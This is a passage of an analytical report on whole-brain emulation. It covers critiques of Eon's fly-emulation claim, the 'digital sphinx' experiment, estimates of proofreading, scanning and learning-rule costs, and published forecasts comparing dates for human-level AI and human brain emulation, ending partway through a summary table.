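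The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected to Eon's claim and the way Eon announced it. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body which already knows how to walk can hide the brain model's mistakes. Even the output of a random number generator could look like fly behaviour once the body had smoothed it out. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so the video can't show whether the brain model was making decisions.

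The Carboncopies Foundation judges a fly emulation by what happens inside the model. A real fly has an internal compass, a group of neurons whose activity tracks the direction it is facing, and an emulation should have one that works the same way. Its responses should also change with its internal state, and a copy of a particular fly should have that fly's memories. Eon's model could not meet these criteria because it had no learning and largely lacked internal states such as hunger.

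Eon conceded most of the technical points. In its own account, the company says the work does not prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He said the company had partly wanted to show people that the field was exciting and no longer science fiction.

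There is little disagreement that Eon's engineers showed that a brain model based on real wiring can choose between a few behaviours while a virtual body feeds information back to it. That is useful engineering, but a short list of rules, such as "if there is dust, groom", could have produced much the same video. The evidence that the model resembles a fly's brain still comes from Shiu's 2024 experiments, and the video adds almost nothing to it.

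### The digital sphinx

When Eon made its announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, had already started an experiment that showed how misleading such a video can be. Her team then rushed out a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, about a virtual animal with a worm's brain and a fly's body.

The team built the brain from the worm's 302 neurons and kept its connections fixed. The fly's body sent sensory signals into the worm's neurons, and an ordinary artificial neural network translated the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of a real walking fly. The hybrid, or sphinx, learned to walk convincingly, even though a worm's neurons do not normally control legs.

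All the learning took place outside the worm's brain. The researchers suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, because the translator only needs signals that are varied enough. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, the sphinx is at most a simulation of a walking fly.

The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* agreed with the warning but wanted stronger evidence. The team had not tried a random network or shuffled the worm's connections, so it had not shown that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Two reviewers pointed out that a worm's crawling and walking are both rhythmic. The translator might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits to time the steps. A worm's brain might be much harder to train for a task such as navigating by sight.

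The experiment also did not test Eon's fly directly. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to connect the brain to the body, whereas Eon's account describes connections that its engineers chose by hand and a walking program trained by imitation. *The digital sphinx*'s reviewers noted that Eon had published neither a paper nor its code, so Brunton's team had no exact method to copy. But both virtual flies have the same weakness, because in each the software trained to walk is separate from the brain model.

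One reviewer asked how the team would have known its model was meaningless if it had used a fly's brain instead of a worm's. Watching the model walk would not have shown this. The simplest check is to scramble the wiring and train the system again. If the simulated animal walks just as well, the wiring did not explain the walking. The visual model that Eon borrowed has passed a similar test. When Lappalainen and colleagues altered its connections, or changed which ones excite and which inhibit, it became much worse at reproducing the activity of real flies' visual neurons.

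Researchers can also test a model against recordings they held back, or silence the same neuron in the model and in a living animal and compare the effects. These tests would matter even more for a human emulation, because language models can already imitate a person convincingly.

### Wiring and activity from the same animal

To run and test a model this way, researchers need to know what the neurons in a mapped brain were doing while the animal was alive, but they rarely have this information. Most modellers take the wiring from one animal and the activity from others, which works only to the extent that the animals are alike. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the shortage of matching data as a more fundamental limit on brain models than computing power.

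Even perfect recordings of neural activity would not be enough to establish how a brain works. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together. A might excite B, B might excite A, or a third cell might excite both. A model using any of these arrangements could reproduce the recording, but silencing A would affect B only in the first. Researchers therefore also have to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

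Researchers could not test every pair of neurons in a fly, because its 140,000 neurons form almost 20 billion ordered pairs. Pospisil and colleagues noticed that only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse, and proposed measuring just those. That would leave about two million, which is still enormous but perhaps manageable. The plan assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. Randi's experiments on the worm showed that this assumption can be wrong, at least in an animal that relies heavily on neuropeptides.

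Nobody can do this for a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest collecting complete data on worms, flies and larval fish, and using them to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour. Modellers would then apply those rules to maps of larger brains. If the rules hold across species, researchers could emulate a mammal's brain without recording most of its neurons.

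To find these rules, researchers will need more chemical detail than electron microscopes provide. They have used expansion microscopy to label over 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain, but not yet in a whole brain at the resolution needed to trace every neuron.

### How much detail is enough

Nobody knows how much chemistry an emulation needs to include. Shiu's success with very simple model neurons suggests that the pattern of connections largely determines some reflexes. In the worm, however, chemicals outside the synapses change where signals go, which suggests that connections alone are not enough. Both results could be right, because a fly's reaction to sugar is fast and fixed, while neuropeptides can act over hours and may matter more for mood, hunger or sleep. A model could therefore pass every test of its reflexes and still be wrong about how the animal would behave hours later.

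Other candidates include glia (brain cells that are not neurons), hormones, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Early electron microscope maps often missed gap junctions, and Shiu's model leaves them out for lack of data.

The most direct way to find out which details a brain emulation needs is to build a model with as much detail as possible, remove one feature at a time, and see when its behaviour goes wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues think the worm may be the only common laboratory animal small enough for the most detailed version of this test. But the worm is unusual in that many of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of the sharp pulses that human neurons use, so a feature that is essential in a worm might be unimportant in a person, or the reverse.

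Learning is the least explored part of brain emulation. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers would have to compare many animals with different experiences, which is expensive even for small pieces of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on how connections change with experience in larval zebrafish, the vertebrate they consider easiest to study as a whole.

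According to the Allen Institute, scientists estimate that full emulations of the fruit fly and the zebrafish could be three to eight years away, or between 2029 and 2034. The Institute does not say whether those emulations would have to learn. Researchers could plausibly emulate a fly with fixed connections in that time, since they already have the fly's wiring diagram and a model that gets two of its circuits mostly right. Emulating a fly that forms new memories as a real one does would require measurements nobody has made yet.

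## How quickly advanced AI could complete a human emulation

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and researchers have not finished emulating the fly's. At the present pace, emulating a human brain could take many decades. AI that can do science might need far less time, and whether human-level AI and whole-brain emulation could arrive close together depends largely on how much less.

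The shortest estimate comes from the memo on emulation and the AI transition. Its author thinks superintelligent AI could deliver a human emulation in about six months if nearly everything worked the first time and somebody spent roughly $10 billion on equipment, but says that, more realistically, it could easily take over a year. Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but doubts that these gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. He does not say how long the delay would be.

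The memo's figures are rough. Several agree with published measurements, and a few are wrong. Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices on cost.

### Proofreading

Software that traces neurons sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two into one. People correct these errors by scrolling through the images, which takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly's neuron and, according to Schons, 40 hours or more for a mouse's. The memo gives 3.5 hours per neuron for the cubic millimetre of human cortex. That is probably too low for whole neurons, because the edges of such a small block cut off their longer branches. Even at that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

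In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, which tries different ways of joining the fragments of a neuron and scores how realistic each shape looks. Its developers trained the scoring network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. On the axons in a block of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software. The developers calculate that proofreading could be up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain assumed.

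An 80-fold gain is about enough to map a mouse brain but far too small for a human one. Schons puts the new pace at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or a year's work for 3,700 people. A human brain would take 18 billion hours, or a year's work for nine million people. The software would have to improve roughly another thousandfold, so that people only spot-checked its work, before anyone could map a human brain.

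There are good reasons to expect AI to get better at proofreading brain maps, because every correction a person makes is also a training example. For *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 expert decisions from maps of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains, and trained a single neural network to correct both wrongly split and wrongly merged neurons. General-purpose AI models are less reliable. In a 2025 test, they judged repairs to split neurons correctly 75–85% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, and were generally poor at finding merges. Proofreading was still the main obstacle when Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) published *Autoproof*, and Brown and colleagues called it the "rate-limiting step" in 2026.

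The research organisation E11 Bio wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its scientists use viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins, which show up as a kind of colour code. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate in a piece of mouse brain. But the neurons have to make the proteins while alive, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying.

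AI could shorten proofreading more than any other step, and it may not need to be human-level to do so. But once proofreading is fast, another step will limit the overall speed. A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research funder, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Faster proofreading would not shorten the imaging, which would take about five of those years with 20 electron microscopes.

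### Scanning

The memo bases its scanning estimate on a mouse's brain of 500 cubic millimetres, which 20 electron microscopes would image in four years, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times as large, so it would need 80 × 2,400, or about 190,000 microscope-years.

Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution, although the memo describes the scan as something that has happened. Published estimates of the microscope time needed are also higher than the memo's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40–50 of the fastest current electron microscopes, or 200–250 microscope-years. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) estimates 140 to 1,500 microscope-years, based on the speeds of three real systems.

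The figure of 140 seems to be a mistake. It comes from a projection that four microscopes could together image a cubic millimetre in 37 days, which is 148 microscope-days per cubic millimetre. At that rate, imaging a mouse brain would take about 200 microscope-years, and imaging a human brain would take about 490,000. The memo's figure of 190,000 is therefore probably too low by a factor of two or three.

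Expansion microscopy could be much faster than electron microscopy, but it isn't yet. The most advanced version for tracing every neuron is LICONN, which Tavakoli and colleagues described in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025). They swelled pieces of mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction, which let a light microscope resolve details about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres deep. They imaged roughly a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would image 1.3 cubic millimetres a year and take about 900,000 years to image a human brain, longer than an electron microscope would take.

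The memo's author then supposes that someone combines LICONN's tissue preparation with faster optics. The Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM microscope records 946 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, against LICONN's 17 million. Dividing 946 by 17 gives a speed-up of about 56, so

900,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 16,000 microscope-years.

Both speeds match the ones in Zanichelli and colleagues, so the arithmetic is sound. But ExA-SPIM is fast partly because its voxels are large, about a micrometre across. To see 20-nanometre details with it, researchers would have to expand the tissue about 50-fold instead of 16-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues call its present resolution "far from sufficient" for tracing every neuron. Collins and colleagues left ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because even 24-fold expansion probably wouldn't be enough. A new lens should reduce the shortfall, but the microscope on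 which the 16,000 figure is based does not exist yet.

Swelling the tissue further improves resolution, but the volume to be imaged grows with the cube of the expansion. At 24-fold, it is 13,824 times as large. Collins and colleagues estimated that imaging a human brain at that expansion would take 373,000 microscope-years with one fast light microscope and 545,000 with another, which is about as slow as electron microscopy. Their best pairing, at about 11,000 microscope-years, used only 4.5-fold expansion and a sharper microscope that images a layer, dissolves it with light and moves on to the next. Nobody has tried this combination either, but the estimate suggests that 16,000 is a reasonable target.

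| Method | Microscope-years for a mouse | Microscope-years for a human | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, the memo | 80 | 190,000 | Projection |
| Electron microscopy, Zanichelli and colleagues | 200–250 | 480,000–600,000 (scaled up by volume) | Projection from a current project |
| LICONN as published | 390 | 900,000 | Measured on a tiny sample |
| LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed | 7 | 16,000 | Never combined |
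| 4.5-fold expansion with layer-by-layer imaging, Collins and colleagues | 4.7 | 11,000 | Never combined |
| 24-fold expansion with fast light microscopes, Collins and colleagues | 155–227 | 373,000–545,000 | Never combined |

To finish in one year, a project would need 16,000 of these microscopes running continuously. ExA-SPIM systems cost $175,000–250,000 each, so the microscopes alone would cost about $3–4 billion. The memo's estimate also includes 1,000–2,000 full-time workers to cut, swell, stain and mount 1.2 million blocks of tissue, each a cubic millimetre. A three-month scan would need four times as many microscopes and people. The chemistry would take several weeks regardless of the budget.

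The memo's appendix contains two mistakes here, though neither changes the figure of 16,000. It gives the width of each swollen block as 16 centimetres, but a one-millimetre block that swells 16-fold is 16 millimetres wide, so the laboratory could store the tissue in about a thousandth of the space. It also allows 6.5 hours to image a block, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of a block. Even at ExA-SPIM's speed, imaging a block would take about five days.

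AI could help by designing the lens, planning the factory and working out which tissue needs the sharpest images, but workers or robots would still have to build the microscopes. According to the memo, the world makes only a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year, so at that rate 16,000 would take decades. The memo describes the expansion as a modest industrial job because the instruments are simple. That seems fair for a government or a large company in a hurry, but the work would still take months or years, and better design could not eliminate that time.

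Cutting the tissue is a less obvious problem. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be over 3.5 metres long, so technicians must divide it. Collins and colleagues know of no proper method for doing so before or after expansion. A bad cut can destroy fine branches and leave software unable to match the two sides. Collins and colleagues guessed that an expansion-based map of a human brain might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, but were very uncertain, and said that researchers should explore X-ray methods before making an enormous investment. X-rays can image thicker pieces, which would mean fewer cuts. One team has resolved individual synapses this way, but only in small frozen samples.

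### Learning rules

After finishing a scan, researchers would still have to work out how the mapped neurons behave. Moment-to-moment signalling is the easier part. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and biophysicists have had good equations for this for decades. Their main disagreement is about how much detail to include. A model that divides each neuron into many compartments needs about 100 times as much computing power as one that treats it as a single point.

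Learning is harder to emulate because it is slower and involves more chemistry. For a synapse to stay stronger for hours or days, the cell has to activate chains of enzymes, switch on genes and build new proteins. Existing models of plasticity reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in a few standard ways. Nobody knows whether these models also hold for the irregular activity of a living brain.

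The memo's author thinks small errors in the learning rules would matter more than small errors in signalling. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, yet changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. The comparison is loose, since an injury damages one part of the brain and a genetic change affects every part, but it is a good reason to distrust an emulation that has passed only short tests.

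To find the learning rules, researchers need many examples of how a neuron of a known type, in a known state, has changed some time after receiving certain inputs. Under the memo's plan, they would grow human neurons from stem cells in plates with hundreds of small wells. They would stimulate the cells, kill them with a fixative at a chosen moment and examine their molecules. They can examine each well at only one moment, so following a change through ten moments takes at least ten wells.

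The stem cells take one to three months to become neurons with working synapses that can strengthen and weaken. More incubators would produce more neurons, but wouldn't make them develop faster. Even an AI that could design the ideal experiment in a second would have to wait for the cells to develop.

The cost depends on how many measurements researchers need:

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost of a one-year programme |
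|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | $0.5–1 trillion |

These estimates come from a memo appendix that Claude wrote, and no published study supports them. Except in the smallest programmes, cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of measurements because each measurement costs about $30–100 in materials and microscope time.

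Nobody knows which row of the table applies. If there are 1,000 types of neuron, testing each in ten starting states, with ten patterns of input, at ten moments, would take a million measurements. If researchers also had to try 100 mixtures of the chemicals that surround neurons, they would need 100 million. The memo treats both totals as possible, and the larger one would cost more than the human scan.

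Several rounds of experiments would also exceed the six-month schedule. If each batch of cells takes two months and researchers need its results to plan the next, four rounds take eight months.

The memo's best case therefore relies on simulating the chemistry of synapses instead of measuring it. Such simulations are currently very expensive. The memo cites a simulation of one enzyme pathway in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 processor-core hours. Learning takes minutes or hours and involves many more pathways, so the memo estimates that one useful simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, even on GPUs. A simulation shows every molecule at every moment, which might make it worth 10 to 100 laboratory measurements, but it would usually still cost more.

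A superintelligent AI might find much faster ways to simulate a synapse. The present method tracks individual molecules millionths of a second at a time, and programmers have often made software far faster by ignoring details that turn out not to matter. But nobody has shown that such a shortcut exists for simulating learning, and researchers would still need laboratory measurements to check it. Of all the assumptions behind the six-month figure, the existence of this shortcut has the least evidence.

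### Testing on animals first

A human scan would destroy the brain, so a team that later learned it should have labelled another protein would need another brain. Schons therefore wants researchers to succeed with a fly or a fish, and then a mouse, before they try a person. The memo's author would want at least one complete mouse, plausibly many, and perhaps monkeys.

The memo allows two months for each cycle of scanning a mouse, building the model and finding out what went wrong, which it calls optimistic. With thousands of microscopes, a project could image all 500 blocks of a mouse brain at once and finish in about five days. Preparing the tissue would take a few weeks, leaving about a month to build the model and test it.

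A month is enough to find out whether a digital mouse walks, eats and learns a maze, but not whether it is still normal a year later. The model might run a few times faster than life, and researchers could record living mice in advance for comparison, but they would have to guess which recordings they would need. Slow errors matter most for a human emulation, because a digital person could seem fine at first and develop problems months later.

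Experiments on mice also can't show whether a model gets language, long-term planning or a sense of self right. The first human emulation would test all of these at once, on somebody who might be able to suffer. For moral reasons, a careful team would stop it often and move slowly, however capable its AI was.

### Why the gains don't multiply

A numerical example illustrates Schons's doubt about dependent steps. If AI makes proofreading 80 times faster and new optics make scanning 56 times faster, the project does not become 4,480 times faster, because the times for successive steps add up. The slowest remaining step soon accounts for most of the total. If a fifth of a 20-year project consists of waiting for cells, animals and chemical reactions, infinitely fast thinking would still leave four years of waiting.

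Steps can also fail. Suppose the project has 30 steps and each has a 90% chance of working on any attempt. The chance that they all work the first time is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. On average, the team would need 3.3 repeat attempts across the whole project. If each repeat takes two months, this adds nearly seven months to the memo's six, for a total of just over a year.

| Chance that an attempt at a step works | Average number of repeats | Added delay at 2 months per repeat | Added delay at 1 year per repeat |
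|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6 | 3 months | 1.6 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 7 months | 3.3 years |
| 70% | 12.9 | 2.1 years | 12.9 years |

How long the project takes depends heavily on how soon the team notices a failure. The team can quickly repeat a bad stain that shows up under the microscope the same week. But if it discovers only from a digital mouse's odd behaviour that it should have measured another protein, it may have to go back almost to the beginning. Schons thinks researchers could well find, late in the project, that they need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

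AI could reduce the number of failures by checking plans more carefully, and it could run several versions of a risky step in parallel. Schons's argument is therefore strong against completing an emulation within six months, but weaker against completing one within five or ten years. He also points out that much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it over years of practice and never write it down. An AI that has read every paper might still have to learn it by trial and error.

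### Human-level AI and superintelligence

The memo's question is how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow, but its answer assumes a superintelligent AI. The gap between human-level AI and emulation also includes the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If superintelligence came three years after human-level AI and then needed 18 months to finish an emulation, the gap would be four and a half years.

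Human-level AI would supply a huge number of capable researchers to a field that now has fewer than 500. They could automate proofreading, write the modelling software, design microscopes and read every result as it came in. They would still need about as many experiments as good human scientists do. They would also need robots or people to carry out the experiments, since human-level AI, as defined here, can do cognitive work but not necessarily physical lab work.

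Superintelligent AI could offer a more valuable advantage by needing fewer experiments. Suppose ordinary researchers would spend 20 years thinking, programming and proofreading, and ten years waiting for experiments and equipment. Human-level AI that did the first part 20 times faster would cut the total from 30 years to 11. Superintelligence that made the first part almost instant and needed only a fifth of the experiments would cut it to about two. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the memo and Schons could both be right about different kinds of AI. More money would help in either case, because independent experiments can run at the same time.

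Two well-known optimists about AI expect a longer delay than the memo does. One is Dario Amodei, who predicted in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought mind uploading was almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles would probably delay it beyond that period. The AI he describes is well above the usual definitions of human level, so he seems to expect a delay of more than five or ten years even with something close to superintelligence.

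The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029. In his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that microscopic robots will be able to copy the contents of a living brain by the early 2040s, more than a decade later. His method wouldn't kill the person being copied, but it depends on machines that nobody knows how to build.

None of these people has published a detailed schedule that others have checked, though the memo comes closest. Superintelligence with a very large budget would probably need at least a year. Human-level AI alone would more likely need between several years and a few decades, mainly because of the learning rules and the tests on animals.

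All these estimates assume that somebody wants an emulation enough to build one. A rich company or government could afford $10 billion of equipment, but it would also have to give the project a large share of its best AI, persuade regulators to allow it, and justify not spending the effort on curing diseases. If advanced AI could finish an emulation in two years but nobody asked it to for twenty, the emulation would arrive more than twenty years after the AI.

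## What published forecasts imply about the gap

Hardly anyone has forecast the gap directly, so estimating it requires combining forecasts of human-level AI with separate forecasts of emulation. There are many AI forecasts, and some change every few months. For human brain emulation, the main sources of dates are a computer model from 2014, an estimate by Schons, and a survey of neuroscientists.

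### Dates for human-level AI

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" would arrive before 2028. That milestone is closer to human-level AI as defined here, but more demanding, because it requires AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

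Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that its earlier forecasts were unclear about this, and said it would start predicting what happens if AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Governments or companies could therefore delay AI past these dates without proving the forecasters wrong.

METR's review of Anthropic was the main reason for the new dates. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group then extrapolated several trends, including employees' estimates of their own productivity and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Most of these methods predicted that the superhuman researcher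 would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the trends describe one company and some rely on reports from its own staff. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Naam thinks the usual charts exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and he includes the group's recent updates in that criticism.

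Some people who build AI also now expect human-level AI sooner than they did. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away. He acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

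In February 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. Their median forecast in 2020 was 50 years away, but over the year to February 2026 the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

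Some evidence suggests that the panel is too cautious. It expected the best model of 2026 to have a time horizon of about 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that had already reached 3.1 hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to expect AGI before 2050, but it isn't enough to determine how many years to subtract from an AGI forecast.

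Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys have moved the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

### Sandberg's model of emulation

The most detailed forecast of emulation is by Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model handles uncertainty by choosing the unknown quantities at random, working out the result, and repeating this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is ready:

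T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

For hardware, the program first picks how much biological detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power required, C. It then picks a computing budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data to predict M(t), the computing power that a dollar will buy in year t. The hardware is ready in the first year when

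M(t) × B ≥ C.

A project with ten times the money can therefore start as early as one with chips ten times cheaper.

In the program, serious, industrial-scale scanning research starts in a random year within the 30 years after 2014. Scanning typically succeeds about ten years later. Work on turning scans into running models starts in the same year, but its finishing date varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg considered this the hardest part to estimate. Money affects only the hardware date, because he did not model a budget for scanning.

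Sandberg's model gives a 2.4% chance of emulation before 2040, 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080. These figures assume that emulation eventually arrives, so they exclude the 20% of scenarios in which computers never become good enough. If those scenarios are included, the chance reaches 50% in about 2072. Sandberg warned against treating the 20% as a serious estimate, and described his model as largely a combination of his own guesses.

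Many people instead quote a median of 2059, from earlier versions of the same paper. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 used computing data that the economist William Nordhaus collected, and gave a 10% chance before 2040, 25% by 2047, 50% by 2059 and 75% by 2074. For version 1.2, Sandberg switched to a different dataset and moved the old results to an appendix. Later authors sometimes credit his figures to the 2008 roadmap, which came out six years before the model.

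The condition matters even more in the older version, because computers never become good enough in 51% of its scenarios. The overall chance of emulation by 2059 is therefore only about 25%, and it never reaches 50%.

Both versions are now old, and events since 2014 suggest later dates for some steps and earlier dates for others. Sandberg's model picks a random year for industrial-scale research to begin, and these years average 2029. Such research seems not to have begun, since the field has fewer than 500 people. Excluding the years already past raises the average to 2035, which would delay the scanning and neuroscience dates by about six years. But his largest computing budget, $1 billion, now looks small compared with what technology companies spend on data centres, and a larger budget would make the hardware ready sooner.

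Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Schons and his colleagues now think missing data are a bigger obstacle than computing power. If they are right, people may get little warning before the first human emulation. When hardware is the bottleneck, researchers can emulate small animals for years before they can afford to emulate a human, whereas a breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress.

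### Hanson's objection to the floor on computing cost

Sandberg's S-shaped curve levels off, so the cost of computing eventually stops falling. Hanson objected to this on Overcoming Bias after reading the version with the 2059 median. In that version, costs approach their minimum by about 2040, and the money available for an emulation never grows.

Hanson called the implication "crazy implausible". If computers never become good enough, growing a brain in a womb would remain cheaper for the rest of history than building an equivalent in a factory. He accepted that physics sets limits and that computing costs may fall more slowly in future. But he saw no reason for them to stop falling while artificial computing was still far more expensive than brains, which he thinks are far from the best possible design. He added that a fixed budget seems to imply that the economy stops growing too.

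This is a strong objection to the scenarios in which emulation never arrives. Sandberg's newer data partly address it by raising the median computing power per dollar in 2100 about a trillionfold (the units differ slightly) and cutting the share of failures from 51% to 20%.

But removing the floor can also make the forecast later. In another appendix, Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curve with exponential growth that never levels off. The median date moved from 2064 to 2115, with a 25% chance by 2101 and 75% by 2129. The forecast is later because the exponential curve follows the slow average growth of the whole historical record and misses the faster growth after 2000. The S-shaped curve captures that faster growth before it levels off.

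A model closer to Hanson's views would keep the recent fast growth, let it slow gradually, and let budgets grow with the economy. Hardware would then be ready earlier in most scenarios, and the emulation date would depend more on scanning and neuroscience, where Sandberg had the least evidence.

### Schons and the neuroscientists

Schons gives a chain of estimates rather than a probability model. He expects researchers to emulate a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. If they do, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

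He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten more years, and the human one 20 to 50 more. His full range for a human emulation runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. He does not say how likely any date is, so the late 2040s can't be taken as his median.

The human estimate also depends on prices continuing to fall. Schons extrapolates from current equipment costs that mapping the wiring of the first human brain would cost about $100 billion, more than he allows for the whole emulation. The mouse date is tight as well. A US National Institutes of Health project aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring map by 2033. Researchers would then have less than seven years to make the map and turn it into a working mouse emulation by the end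 of the 2030s.

Neuroscientists outside the emulation field are much less hopeful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. They asked in what year someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. The table gives the median answers.

| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
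|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are coarse because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. They could also answer "Never", so these dates, unlike Sandberg's, don't assume that emulation is feasible. Only about a tenth of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved.

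Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues wrote to about 4,100 working addresses, so fewer than 8% of the people they contacted took part. Enthusiasm for emulation probably didn't influence who replied, since the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory. Most respondents came from a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and neuroscientists in other fields might have answered differently. Expertise in memory or neural modelling also doesn't make someone good at predicting technology a century ahead.

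The survey's median date for a human brain emulation is more than 75 years later than Schons's optimistic date, partly because Schons means a generic emulation, while the survey asked about one whose behaviour would be indistinguishable from that of the particular brain it copied. Schons also assumes generous funding, whereas survey respondents had to guess how much there would be.

Schons's forecast and the survey's also differ on small animals, where the difference between a generic and a personal emulation should matter less. Schons thinks a fly or fish emulation could be ready by 2034, but the survey's median for a worm is 2045. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, many fly neuroscientists thought that uploading a fly was probably decades away, though by a high standard: the uploaded fly must be able to do everything the original could. Events will settle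 this disagreement fairly soon. If nobody has convincingly emulated a fly or fish by the mid-2030s, Schons's date for a human will be much harder to defend.

### The dates side by side

| Forecast | Date of forecast | What must exist | Condition | Chance and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-level AI** | | | | |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
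| Metaculus, from 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AI that meets four criteria, including robotics | None | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
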